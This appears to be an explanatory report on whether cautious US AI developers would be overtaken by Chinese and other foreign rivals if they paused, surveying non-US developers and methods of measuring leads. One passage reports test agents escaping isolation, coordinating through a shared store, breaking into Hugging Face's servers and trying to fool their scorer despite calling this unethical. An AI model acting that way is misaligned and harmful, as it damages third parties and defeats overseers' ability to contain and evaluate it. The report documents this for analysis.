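# Competition from AI developers outside the United States and the risk that cautious developers fall behind

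## The argument that slowing down lets others get there first

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Several companies, most of them American, are trying to build it, and some of the people who run them say that the work is moving too fast for safety measures to keep up. The obvious remedy is to slow down. The usual objection is that if one developer slows down, another will get there first and may be less careful. In the United States, people who make this argument usually have China in mind.

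This argument has already led one leading developer, Anthropic, to change its written policy. The US company, which makes the Claude models, publishes a safety framework that sets out which tests and safeguards a model needs before the company trains it further or releases it. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The company dropped that promise in a February 2026 rewrite. The July 2026 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), explains that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* gives a second reason for the change, which has less to do with rivals. The old rules gave the company an incentive not to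 declare that a model had reached a dangerous level of ability, because doing so would have triggered costly safeguards or even a pause.

### Terms

Developers define AGI differently, which matters when people argue about who is close to it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) uses a demanding definition, under which AGI would match the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks and superintelligence would be far beyond that. The paper cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts put a 50% chance on AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. It notes that the estimated dates have since moved much closer, and that a few writers believe AGI is already here.

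A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, test and run models. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, so its developer cannot take it back after release.

A lead is the time a follower needs to match what the leader can do now. Suppose that in January company A finishes a model that can do a programming job that takes a skilled person a full day. Company B, in the same country, matches this ability in February, and company C, abroad, does so in July. A then leads B by one month and C by six.

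The same lag in months can mean a small or a large difference in ability, depending on how fast AI is improving. This is why the debate so often turns to recursive self-improvement, in which AI models are used to build more capable successors, which in turn build theirs. Anthropic's policy illustrates the effect with an ordinary year in which developers use three times as much compute and use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain overall. If AI doubled the rate of progress, one year would bring two years' worth, or a gain of about 81 times. C's six-month lag would then be a ninefold gap instead of the threefold gap of an ordinary year. A pause or a late start of the same length would therefore leave a developer further behind in the fast year.

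### The five steps

The full argument has five steps.

1. Several developers can build AGI, or soon will be able to.
2. Care takes time.
3. The others will not wait.
4. Whoever is first gains outsized influence over what happens next.
5. So a careful developer that waits hands that influence to a less careful one.

The first step depends on who has the compute, researchers and money, and on how far behind they are. A rival five years behind would not overtake a developer that spent three more months on testing. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) cites *Fortune*'s reporting that the United States has 74% of the world's compute and that its companies remain months ahead of Chinese ones in performance. A lead of months is short enough to make the step plausible. But the step also requires that followers can get there on their own. If a follower makes much of its progress by learning from the leader's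 models, it may slow down when the leader does. *America First*, an essay on coordination between US companies, raises this possibility for open-weight models from other countries but calls it speculation.

Many versions of the argument are weakest on how much time caution takes, because people use the word for very different things. Some mean tests, reports and security rules. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold US advantage in compute and estimates that safety advocates' concrete demands would affect the race by perhaps 1 to 2%. A 2% loss would reduce a tenfold advantage to 9.8-fold. Others mean a long delay, which Anthropic's chief executive now wants. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that even one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers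 spent the time on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. A delay of a year or two is longer than a lead of "months". The argument is therefore much stronger against a long slowdown by one side than against better testing, where it has little force.

The third step holds even if no one else is racing. A follower that keeps working at its normal speed, without aiming for AGI, will eventually pass a leader that has stopped. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, there is more room for an agreement, but the third step still holds. It would fail if the follower also slowed down, whether because of a treaty, its own fears or the lack of a leader to learn from.

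The fourth step has a strong, military form and a weaker one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the strong case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. This depends heavily on recursive self-improvement, since a lead of a few months would have to grow into an advantage no rival could counter. Rendall and colleagues report several grounds for doubt. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence. Other writers expect spies to wipe out any advantage quickly, and sceptics of rapid change point out that a brilliant design still has to be procured and produced. Anthropic makes the weaker argument in its scenarios for 2028, that the countries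 which lead in AI can shape the rules and norms that govern it. That could be true without any explosion in capability, although coming second would then also do less harm.

Both forms of the argument assume that the first developer controls what it has built, which Rendall and colleagues question. A superintelligence that escaped human control would itself hold the dominant position, and the nationality of the company that trained it would hardly matter.

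The last step of the argument assumes that the next developer in line is less careful, which depends on the particular companies and the governments over them. It also assumes, though people often leave this out, that the careful developer stays careful while it hurries. If it can keep its place only by skipping the tests that made it the careful one, the world gets a rushed AGI either way, and it is hard to see what the developer's effort has achieved. Anthropic answers that a developer at the front can still do safety research and influence the rest of the industry. That benefit is real, but its size is uncertain, and it has to outweigh the danger of one more company going fast.

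Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Defecting here means continuing at full speed. The comparison holds only if coming second is very harmful. A developer that expects little harm from second place, or that expects a rushed AGI to be a disaster for its owner too, may have good reason to slow down alone.

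### From a model in 2013 to the summer of 2026

The worry had entered the academic literature by 2013, when *Racing to the precipice*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, modelled teams that skimp on safety precautions to finish first. It reached a wide public after the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on March 22, 2023. The letter, which gathered more than 31,000 signatures, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter addressed the worry by asking that the pause be public and verifiable and include "all key actors", and that governments impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange one quickly.

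Within weeks of the 2023 proposal for a six-month pause, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt said that a pause would "simply benefit China" (Prakash, 2023, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn't support a 6-month A.I. pause*). In the same interview, he also warned of a race to the bottom in which companies release systems they do not understand. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company Alphabet, preferred regulation and would not comply with the proposal. No general pause followed. Amodei later agreed with Schmidt about competition, telling ChinaTalk that the argument about China jumping ahead was "absolutely correct". He also objected to the 2023 proposal because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones.

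By 2024 this argument had become a policy proposal. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) listed statements by company heads, governments and commentators that favoured a race or implied that one had begun, but denied that the United States and China were racing yet.

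Disclosures by AI companies changed the debate in 2026. In April, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for almost two decades. In June, it called for a mechanism to allow a globally coordinated pause, and said that Claude was now writing more than 80% of its internal code. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems.

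Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, give the most detailed outside account of that incident. On July 8 OpenAI began a test of hacking skills that launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly isolated from the rest. A large share of the tasks were impossible to solve by the permitted route. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found that they could leave messages for one another in an internal software store. About 1,200 agents used it as a message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and managed to run their own code on its servers. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. In their recorded reasoning,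 they acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and unethical. The investigators, two from the testing organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. They warn that errors probably remain. GPT-5.6 Sol also ran about 5% of the agents in the incident. Nearly all the others ran on a research prototype that, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company never intended to release.

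Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the breach forced the company to pause its own model training. By late August, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), OpenAI had slowed frontier development while it strengthened its safeguards. A leading developer thus accepted a delay for the sake of safety without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

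On July 28, 1,224 people at frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The text, reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, says that every company and every country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a joint slowdown, but do not ask for the slowdown itself. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement.

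On September 12 Amodei went further and called for slower progress now, with a plan ranging from outside inspectors to agreements between governments. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk of SpaceX, Altman, and Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, all backed the essay's direction within nine hours. Opponents repeated the old objection just as quickly. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that refusing would show the appeal was an attempt to capture the regulators or an election stunt. President Trump opposed any slowdown, saying the United States must keep its lead. According to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*, China called the idea a "Cold War tactic".

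### Two races

This argument often conflates a race between companies with a race between countries, but a pause can affect the two differently. Suppose companies A and B are in one country and company C is in another. A is one month ahead of B and six months ahead of C, and all three improve at the same steady speed. If A alone stops for three months, B passes it after one month and ends up two months ahead. A has then lost its lead, but its country still leads C by five months because of B.

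If A and B both stop for three months, A keeps its one-month lead over B, and their country's lead over C falls from six months to three. C moves ahead only if both stop for more than six months. Amodei's essay sets the same limit on coordinated slowing, saying that democracies can slow down by at most the lead their companies have over China's. This calculation assumes that C's speed doesn't depend on A's and B's. If C has been learning from their models, the country's lead shrinks by less than the length of the pause. *America First* sketches a case in which US companies slow the frontier together and keep their lead.

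People also disagree about which of the two races exists. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length the view that the contest between the United States and China for global dominance began as a fiction and in important respects remains one, while the real race to AGI is among companies based mostly in the United States. Trump's statements in 2026 make the first claim harder to maintain for the American side, but the second still matters for the five steps. When A's nearest rival is another American company, A's pause benefits B, which answers to the same laws and the same government. A can still fear that B is reckless, but it cannot use the dangers of Chinese dominance as its reason for not letting B overtake it.

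Anthropic's own documents refer to both races. In its policy, Anthropic promises to delay if it has, or is about to have, a model able to automate its own research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic could make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believed that it had a significant lead. A close competitor would end this commitment whether it was in California or Beijing. Anthropic also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to have one, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It would then hold back until its own precautions were at least as good as theirs. Outside these two situations, the company says that it would strongly consider pausing but doesn't commit to it. Amodei's limit, by contrast, depends only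 on the lead over China, and it allows a much longer delay, provided that the American companies delay together.

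## Who is building advanced AI outside the United States

The example with companies A, B and C had only one foreign rival, C. The downside of a pause by the American companies depends on how many developers could take C's role and whether they are trying to. Many organisations outside the United States build AI models, and some have announced that they are working on AGI, but very few can pay for a frontier model. Almost all of those few are Chinese. The main exception is Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company.

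### Counting AGI projects in 2017 and 2020

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a US think tank, made the first systematic count. Baum (2017), in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, found 45 active projects, most of them at universities or companies and almost all in the United States or an allied country. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, found 72. These were based in 23 countries, or 37 countries if partners and branch offices are included.

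Fitzgerald and colleagues searched a wide range of public sources for projects. They began with the 2017 list, read the AGI field's own journal and conference proceedings, searched Google and Google Scholar, and followed up tips from readers. They also searched Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They counted a project as active if it had shown any activity in the previous three years, even if only an update to its website.

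The number of projects on the list rose from 45 to 72 mostly because of better searching. Of the 39 new projects, 25 were found on Crunchbase or GitHub, which Baum had not searched in 2017, and 24 had already been active that year. The corrected figure for 2017 is 70, so the number of projects had barely grown.

Of the 72 AGI projects that Fitzgerald and colleagues identified, 32 were based in the United States, five in China and four in Britain. Private companies ran 39 of the projects, alone or with others, and listed companies ran six. Universities ran 15, non-profit organisations six and governments three, while seven had no institution behind them. (A few projects are counted twice.) The only two projects run entirely within a government were at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Fitzgerald and colleagues found no public evidence that any military was pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes,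 though they did not try to assess secret programmes.

The survey's count of 72 projects is a lower bound. It used only published information and searched mainly in English, so it must have missed some Chinese, Russian and Japanese work. Some projects also keep quiet at first. Six that were active in 2017 had no public presence until later, which suggests that about six more were active but not publicly visible in 2020.

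A larger gap arose because Fitzgerald and colleagues left out projects that worked only on deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, unless the developers explicitly said they wanted to build AGI. There were too many such projects to examine one by one, and experts disagreed about whether the technique could lead to AGI. Deep learning has since produced every frontier model, so the list of 72 projects now looks odd. Its four largest projects were OpenAI, DeepMind and two brain simulations in Lausanne. Only Tencent is on the list among the seven Chinese companies that matter most today.

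The largest AI projects have also grown. In 2020, a project with about 50 full-time staff counted as large. Seed, the AI research division of the Chinese company ByteDance, now has about 2,000, and staff account for less than half the cost of a frontier model. Five-person projects still exist, but they aren't the competitors people worry will overtake Anthropic during a pause.

High costs have also reduced the number of Chinese developers. According to Caixin Global's *China's AI Titans Escalate Battle for Control of Digital Gateways* (2025), by the end of 2025 several of the start-ups known as China's "AI Tigers" had stopped developing their own foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which products are built. Those that continued were losing money heavily. Zhipu, for example, lost 2.36 billion yuan on revenue of 191 million in the first half of that year.

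Wealthier newcomers have replaced some of the developers that dropped out. In *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*, Osawa describes large companies from other industries that now develop language models from scratch, and compares this to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash doing the same. The newsletter Interconnects has listed 19 Chinese developers of open models alone. So the field still has many developers, but those that remain either have a profitable business to draw on or can raise billions from investors.

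### The Chinese companies

ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has the most money to spend. Its revenue was $186 billion last year, mostly from advertising, according to CafeF's *Canh bạc AI trị giá 600 tỷ USD* (2026). Its AI spending is less clear. Exame's *Na China sem ChatGPT e Claude, a IA favorita* (2026), which draws on the *Financial Times*, gives a budget of about 200 billion yuan ($29.4 billion) for AI infrastructure in 2026 and mentions projections of up to $70 billion. Bloomberg reported in May that managers were considering spending $70 billion this year and $100 billion next year. Some of that would go to work other than the pursuit of AGI, including ByteDance's cloud business, chip development and its chatbot, Doubao, which has about 336 million monthly users.

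On December 3, 2026, Zhu Wenjia, a manager at ByteDance's Seed division, gave its first detailed public account of its plans. *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线* (邓 and 张, 2026) reports that Zhu said the aim was AGI and acknowledged a fairly clear gap with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. ByteDance has chosen not to invest in any outside developer of general-purpose models, because it wants to put all its resources into making its own training runs as large as possible. It has also set up a group for long-term research, Seed Edge, whose members have no performance targets. Zhu admitted that the plan might fail and leave ByteDance in a very weak position.

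Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, announced a similar goal much earlier. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) records that Alibaba's research academy presented a model with a trillion parameters in June 2021 and said that it wanted to build the world's leading AGI model. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and their count is a rough measure of its size. Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max, which has about 2.4 trillion parameters, in August 2026. In September it announced plans for a Qwen model with five to ten trillion.

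Tencent, which runs the messaging service WeChat, develops a family of models called Hunyuan. Its AI Lab was one of the 72 projects of 2020. Interconnects described Hunyuan as better known for video and 3D models than for language models, and its licences as unusually strict for a Chinese company. Later, in July 2026, a Tencent model reached the top five by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose among hundreds of models. The other four places went to Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Tencent also has large stakes in DeepSeek and Moonshot.

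DeepSeek started in 2023 as an offshoot of a hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng had co-founded. It took no outside money until June 2026, when it raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion). According to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026), the investors had to accept a five-year lock-up and received no voting rights. Only China's state-backed AI fund invested directly and kept its voting rights. Before the deal, Liang told investors that AGI research would come before short-term profit.

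DeepSeek raised about 100 billion yuan ($15 billion) in a second funding round in the autumn. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026) puts the company's implied value at $86 billion and Liang's remaining share at 67.4%. Because Liang has that much control, his stated preference for research over profit carries more weight than such statements usually do. A stock market listing, possible in 2027, could reduce that weight.

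Moonshot is the smallest of the well-known Chinese developers, with about 300 people. Yang Zhilin, who studied at Carnegie Mellon University and worked at Meta and Google, founded it with several technologists from Tsinghua University in Beijing. Its investors include Tencent, the state-backed operator China Mobile and a Beijing government fund, according to The Business Times' *China's Moonshot AI in talks on pre-IPO funds at US$50 billion value* (2026). In July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and was then the largest open-weight model. The company's annualised revenue, the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve, rose from $300 million in June to more than $1 billion in August.

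Zhipu, which trades as Z.ai, and MiniMax have both listed their shares in Hong Kong, so their finances are public. The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026) puts Zhipu's revenue at 954 million yuan for the first six months of 2026, its loss at 2 billion yuan and its research spending at 2.1 billion yuan. MiniMax (2026) reported revenue of $116.6 million for the same period, an adjusted loss of $293 million and research spending of $296.9 million. Each company spent more than twice its revenue on research. MiniMax had $1.3 billion in cash at the end of June, which would cover about two years of losses if they stayed at that rate, but they more than doubled in the past year.

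Zhipu's annualised sales reached $1.6 billion in August, according to NDTV Profit's *China AI Star Moonshot Eyes $2 Billion Annualized Sales In 2026* (2026). That implies about $133 million for the month, nearly as much as in the whole first half of the year. The growth may be real, but one month is a poor basis for a year's forecast, and analysts at J.P. Morgan expected only 5 billion yuan, or roughly $735 million, for all of 2026.

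Chinese AI developers earn and raise far less than their American rivals, even if the reported figures are accurate. Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax together had annualised revenue of about $3.4 billion in August, about 3% of the combined total that Anthropic ($65 billion) and OpenAI ($40 billion) had reached by the middle of the year. The funding gap is somewhat smaller. DeepSeek's two rounds come to about $22 billion, while OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised more than $100 billion, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*.

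If the American companies stopped developing more advanced models, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent would be best able to pay for several more generations, because they earn their money from other businesses. The start-ups depend on investors, who have so far been more enthusiastic the closer a start-up's latest model comes to the best American ones. It is unclear what these investors would fund in that case. They might see a chance to take the lead, or they might start to demand profits.

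### What the companies mean by AGI

At least four of the seven developers have named AGI as a goal: ByteDance, Alibaba, DeepSeek and MiniMax. Translations can add or drop the word "general". In Chinese, MiniMax (2026) calls itself a leading "general artificial intelligence" company, but the opening line of its English results has only "artificial intelligence".

Hannas and colleagues examined the Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, in hundreds of documents and concluded that it means AI that is more broadly capable than today's, whether it falls short of human intelligence, matches it or exceeds it. A Chinese institute with "general AI" in its name may therefore be promising less than an American reader assumes. This caution applies less to the companies of 2026, which often write "AGI" in Latin letters. Zhu's talk expressed hopes of curing diseases and discovering new laws of physics,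 much as a company in San Francisco might.

A developer's stated goal is weak evidence of what it is trying to build, because an ambitious goal helps to recruit researchers and impress investors. Developers may also leave real goals unstated. Fitzgerald and colleagues found that 45 of their 72 projects belonged to companies, yet only three gave profit as a goal. Spending is better evidence, and by that measure ByteDance and Alibaba, which plan to build much larger models, are aiming at the frontier whatever their stated goals.

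### Sixteen models in a month

The Chinese companies did not slow down when Amodei called for it in September 2026. The Japanese newspaper *Nikkei* counted 16 new models that month from ten leading Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi. *Nikkei* included models that generate images or speech but left out those that only improve on another company's model. *不聽美企喊放慢*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, gives the fullest account of the count.

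The same account gives longer-term figures from BenchLM, a site that tracks AI models. Eight Chinese companies released two large language models from January to March, 17 from April to June and 20 from July to September. The first number is so low that part of the increase may come from changes in which models the site lists. American companies released 59 models over the nine months, compared with the Chinese total of 39. NDTV counts 10 to 12 or more releases by the major American developers in September alone, but that figure includes updates and variants, so it doesn't compare well with *Nikkei*'s 16.

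The number of models a company releases is a poor measure of how close it is to AGI. Many of the September models were small, cheap versions of existing ones, such as DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and Zhipu's GLM-5.3-FlashX. Companies build these because AI agents process huge amounts of text and customers want to pay less for it. A company could release one every week without getting closer to the frontier. Alibaba's plan to build a model two to four times the size of its current one is more relevant to who is nearing AGI than a dozen such releases.

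The number of models released is better evidence about developers' willingness to slow down. NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month* cites a *Nikkei Asia* report that an engineer who worked on DeepSeek's V4.1 models rejected slowing down because he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable. One engineer doesn't speak for his company or country, but evidence about the dangers of AI wouldn't answer his objection, because it concerns who would benefit from a pause.

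### What the Chinese government wants

The Chinese government's published plans emphasize using AI more than reaching AGI first. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued an "AI Plus" plan with targets up to 2035 for bringing AI into the rest of the economy, according to Meta-Guide's *China's Hundred Model War and the Race That Reshaped Global AI*. By the end of that year, 1,183 generative AI services had completed the registration that China requires before a public launch. Sato Ichiro of Japan's National Institute of Informatics told *Nikkei*, when asked about the September releases, that China values AI for industry and science and will not slow down.

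Sato's remark combines a focus on factories with a refusal to wait, two positions that people often treat as opposites. A government can hold both because factories also benefit from better models. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor and co-founder of Zhipu, has made this connection explicitly. According to the newsletter AI Under Heaven, he envisions an economy in which the wealth that AI brings depends on how intelligent the models are. In his view, China therefore has to raise the "intelligence ceiling", and so far its researchers have mostly made models more efficient.

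Older Chinese documents sound more competitive. China's 2017 national AI plan aimed to make the country the world's leading AI power by 2030 and mentioned a "first-mover advantage". Hannas and colleagues read the phrase as a hope that recursive self-improvement would keep widening the leader's advantage, which is close to what Americans fear from China. But the plan appeared five years before ChatGPT, and most of what the government has done since fits the aim of spreading AI through industry at least as well as the aim of leading the world.

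The Chinese state's AI fund also has voting rights in DeepSeek, and government-backed investors hold shares in Moonshot. These stakes give officials a say in the companies and some information about them, but they don't amount to a state AGI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and DeepSeek's founder still controls two-thirds of the company. The government's other main priority, self-reliance in technology, could either slow AI development or encourage it. It favours Chinese chips, which may hold a company back for now, but it also makes dependence on American models look like a weakness.

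For a leader considering a slowdown, whether a rival is racing to AGI or trying to use AI everywhere matters most in negotiations. A government that wants productive factories may accept limits on the most dangerous models if it can keep the useful ones.

### What universities still contribute

The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), a state-backed institute trying to build AGI, opened in 2020 under Zhu Songchun, a former researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, BIGAI has deliberately avoided very large language models. It instead works on systems that draw on research into the brain and cognition and learn to do a great deal from few examples, as people do. Zhu calls this approach "small data, big task". CSET says BIGAI has recruited about 30 leading scientists from American and British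 universities.

Zhu has told senior state bodies that the project is as important as "two bombs, one satellite", the programme that gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite. The comparison shows his ambition, and perhaps his skill at raising funds, but it doesn't show that the government agrees.

If BIGAI's small-data approach worked, the usual measures of a lead would become less reliable. Estimates of how far China is behind rest mostly on chips and on tests of large language models. A developer with a method that needs little data and compute could be well behind on both measures and still catch up, and a pause in large training runs would not affect it. This is possible in principle, but so far every Chinese model that has come close to the American frontier has come from a company that trains large language models with large amounts of data and compute. The small-data approach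 has produced no comparable result.

Few universities could afford to follow the companies. MiniMax, one of the smaller competitors, spent almost $300 million on research in six months, more than any ordinary research grant covers. It attributed most of the increase in its spending to cloud computing for training. The number of university projects was already falling before costs rose so sharply. Fitzgerald and colleagues found 15 in 2020, down from 21 three years earlier. Projects had ended mainly because the people leading them moved to other work or retired.

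Universities supply the researchers. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, and a growing share of them stay to work there, according to the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours. Many others train in the United States first. Yang of Moonshot did, and Wu Yonghui, who heads ByteDance's Seed, joined from Google DeepMind in February 2025. A pause in American training runs would do nothing to stop this movement, and could speed it up if ambitious researchers left for companies still building advanced AI.

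Universities also supply AI companies with founders. Tsinghua produced Moonshot's founding team and Zhipu's co-founder Tang, who still teaches there. AI Under Heaven credits the classes of Tang and the computer scientist Andrew Yao with encouraging experimentation and original research in a business that otherwise rewards quick imitation. New methods also come out of universities, as deep learning did in Toronto and Montreal. Universities publish most of what they find, so a new method soon reaches every developer, cautious or not, that can afford to try it.

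Some public institutions train their own models at a much smaller scale. In 2025 the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL, with the national supercomputing centre, released Apertus, which researchers and public bodies can inspect from end to end because its training data and methods are public along with its parameters. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, a fortieth as many as Kimi K3. In the same year the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi released K2 Think, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters that shows how much a university can do by building on another developer's model, in this case one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Neither Apertus nor K2 Think would put its makers in the lead if the leading companies stopped development.

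### Frontier or independence

Outside the United States and China, most developers want to avoid depending on foreign suppliers. George Chen of the consultancy Asia Group told Bloomberg that many countries don't want to take a side between the two powers yet (*China's AI blitz puts OpenAI and Anthropic in a 'death zone'*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). A country worried about dependence needs a good enough model under its own control, not the best one in the world, so a pause by the leaders would give it no particular reason to speed up.

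Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) calls France's Mistral Europe's best answer to the American and Chinese companies. It says Mistral appeals to European businesses because they can use its open-weight models without handing their data to an American supplier. Canada's Cohere also sells to businesses, competing with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Its market is more specialised than theirs, and a company can do well in it without approaching AGI.

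The Japanese online retailer and bank Rakuten tunes its models mainly for Japanese speakers. Sakana AI, a Japanese company founded by former Google researchers, claims that its Fugu Ultra can match the performance of Anthropic's Mythos. Fugu Ultra combines American companies' models and treats them as interchangeable. This is a frontier result of a kind, but it depends on other companies' models. If the American companies paused, Sakana could keep finding better combinations for a while, but the underlying models would stop improving.

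South Korea has made independence in AI a state programme. In 2025 its government chose five teams, led by companies such as Naver, LG and SK Telecom, to develop national models that reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading ones. The United Arab Emirates has more money for its size and has spent it on a government research institute, which makes the Falcon models, and on the university behind K2 Think. Both countries could end up close behind the leading developers, but neither has yet produced a model that poses a serious competitive threat to OpenAI.

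Britain is the exception because Google DeepMind is based there. The 2020 survey listed DeepMind as British and as one of the four largest AGI projects, and it is still among the handful of developers at the frontier. Google has owned it since 2014, so people normally include it when they say that American companies are ahead of China. But much of DeepMind works under British law, so the British government would have some influence over a coordinated slowdown that it would not have if DeepMind were in California.

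The table lists the main developers outside the United States as of late 2026, with their most capable or most recent prominent models.

| Country | Developer | Type of body | Aim | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | ByteDance | Private technology group | AGI | Seedance 2.5 (video); Doubao (chatbot) |
| China | Alibaba | Listed technology group | AGI (stated in 2021) | Qwen3.8-Max |
| China | Tencent | Listed technology group | Models for its own services and for developers | Hunyuan family |
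| China | DeepSeek | Start-up under its founder's control | AGI before short-term profit | V4 Pro; V4.1-Flash |
| China | Moonshot | Start-up preparing to list | Frontier models for programmers and businesses | Kimi K3 |
| China | Zhipu (Z.ai) | Listed start-up | A higher "intelligence ceiling" | GLM-5.3 |
| China | MiniMax | Listed start-up | AGI | M3 |
| China | BIGAI | State-backed institute | AGI from small data | No very large language model, by choice |
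| Britain | Google DeepMind | Company owned by Google | AGI | Gemini family |
| France | Mistral | Company | Independence from American suppliers | Mistral open-weight family |
| Canada | Cohere | Company | AI for businesses | Command family |
| Japan | Sakana AI | Company | Frontier performance from other developers' models | Fugu Ultra |
| Japan | Rakuten | Online retailer and bank | Models for Japanese speakers | Rakuten AI |
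| South Korea | LG, SK Telecom and others | Companies in a state programme | Independence, close behind the frontier | EXAONE (LG) |
| United Arab Emirates | Technology Innovation Institute; Mohamed bin Zayed University | State institute; university | Independence | Falcon; K2 Think |
| Switzerland | ETH Zurich and EPFL | Public universities | An open public model | Apertus |

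## How far behind the other developers are

How long an American developer could pause before a Chinese company overtook it depends on how far behind the Chinese companies are. Estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models between five weeks and a year behind the best American ones. The estimates differ mostly because people measure different abilities and start counting from different dates.

### Computing a lead

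The usual way to measure the gap is to find the day a leader first matched the follower's score and count the days from then until the follower's release. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with a scale that the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over several years. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337 on it. The first closed model (one that people can use but not download) to reach that level was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, on September 1, 2026. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, so the model was 64 days behind at release.

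Even in this simple case, the lag depends on which date is used. Moonshot began selling access to K3.1 Pro on October 23 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), and using that date gives a lag of 52 days. Raschka also gives the lag as of December 3, which was 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared by then. A follower's lag grows by one day each day until its next release, then drops, so figures from release day show the lag at its smallest.

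Estimates of how far behind a model is also depend on the method, because two models rarely get the same score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which GPT-5 scores 150. DeepSeek-R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous, came out on January 20, 2025 and scores 139.3. That is between OpenAI's o1-mini, released on September 12, 2024, at 136.6 and OpenAI's o1, released on December 17, at 142.7. R1 came out 34 days after o1, the first model to beat its score, and 130 days after o1-mini, the last leading model whose score it had passed. Drawing a straight line between the o1-mini and o1 scores gives a lag of about 87 days. So three valid methods put R1 about one, three or four months behind on the same scale.

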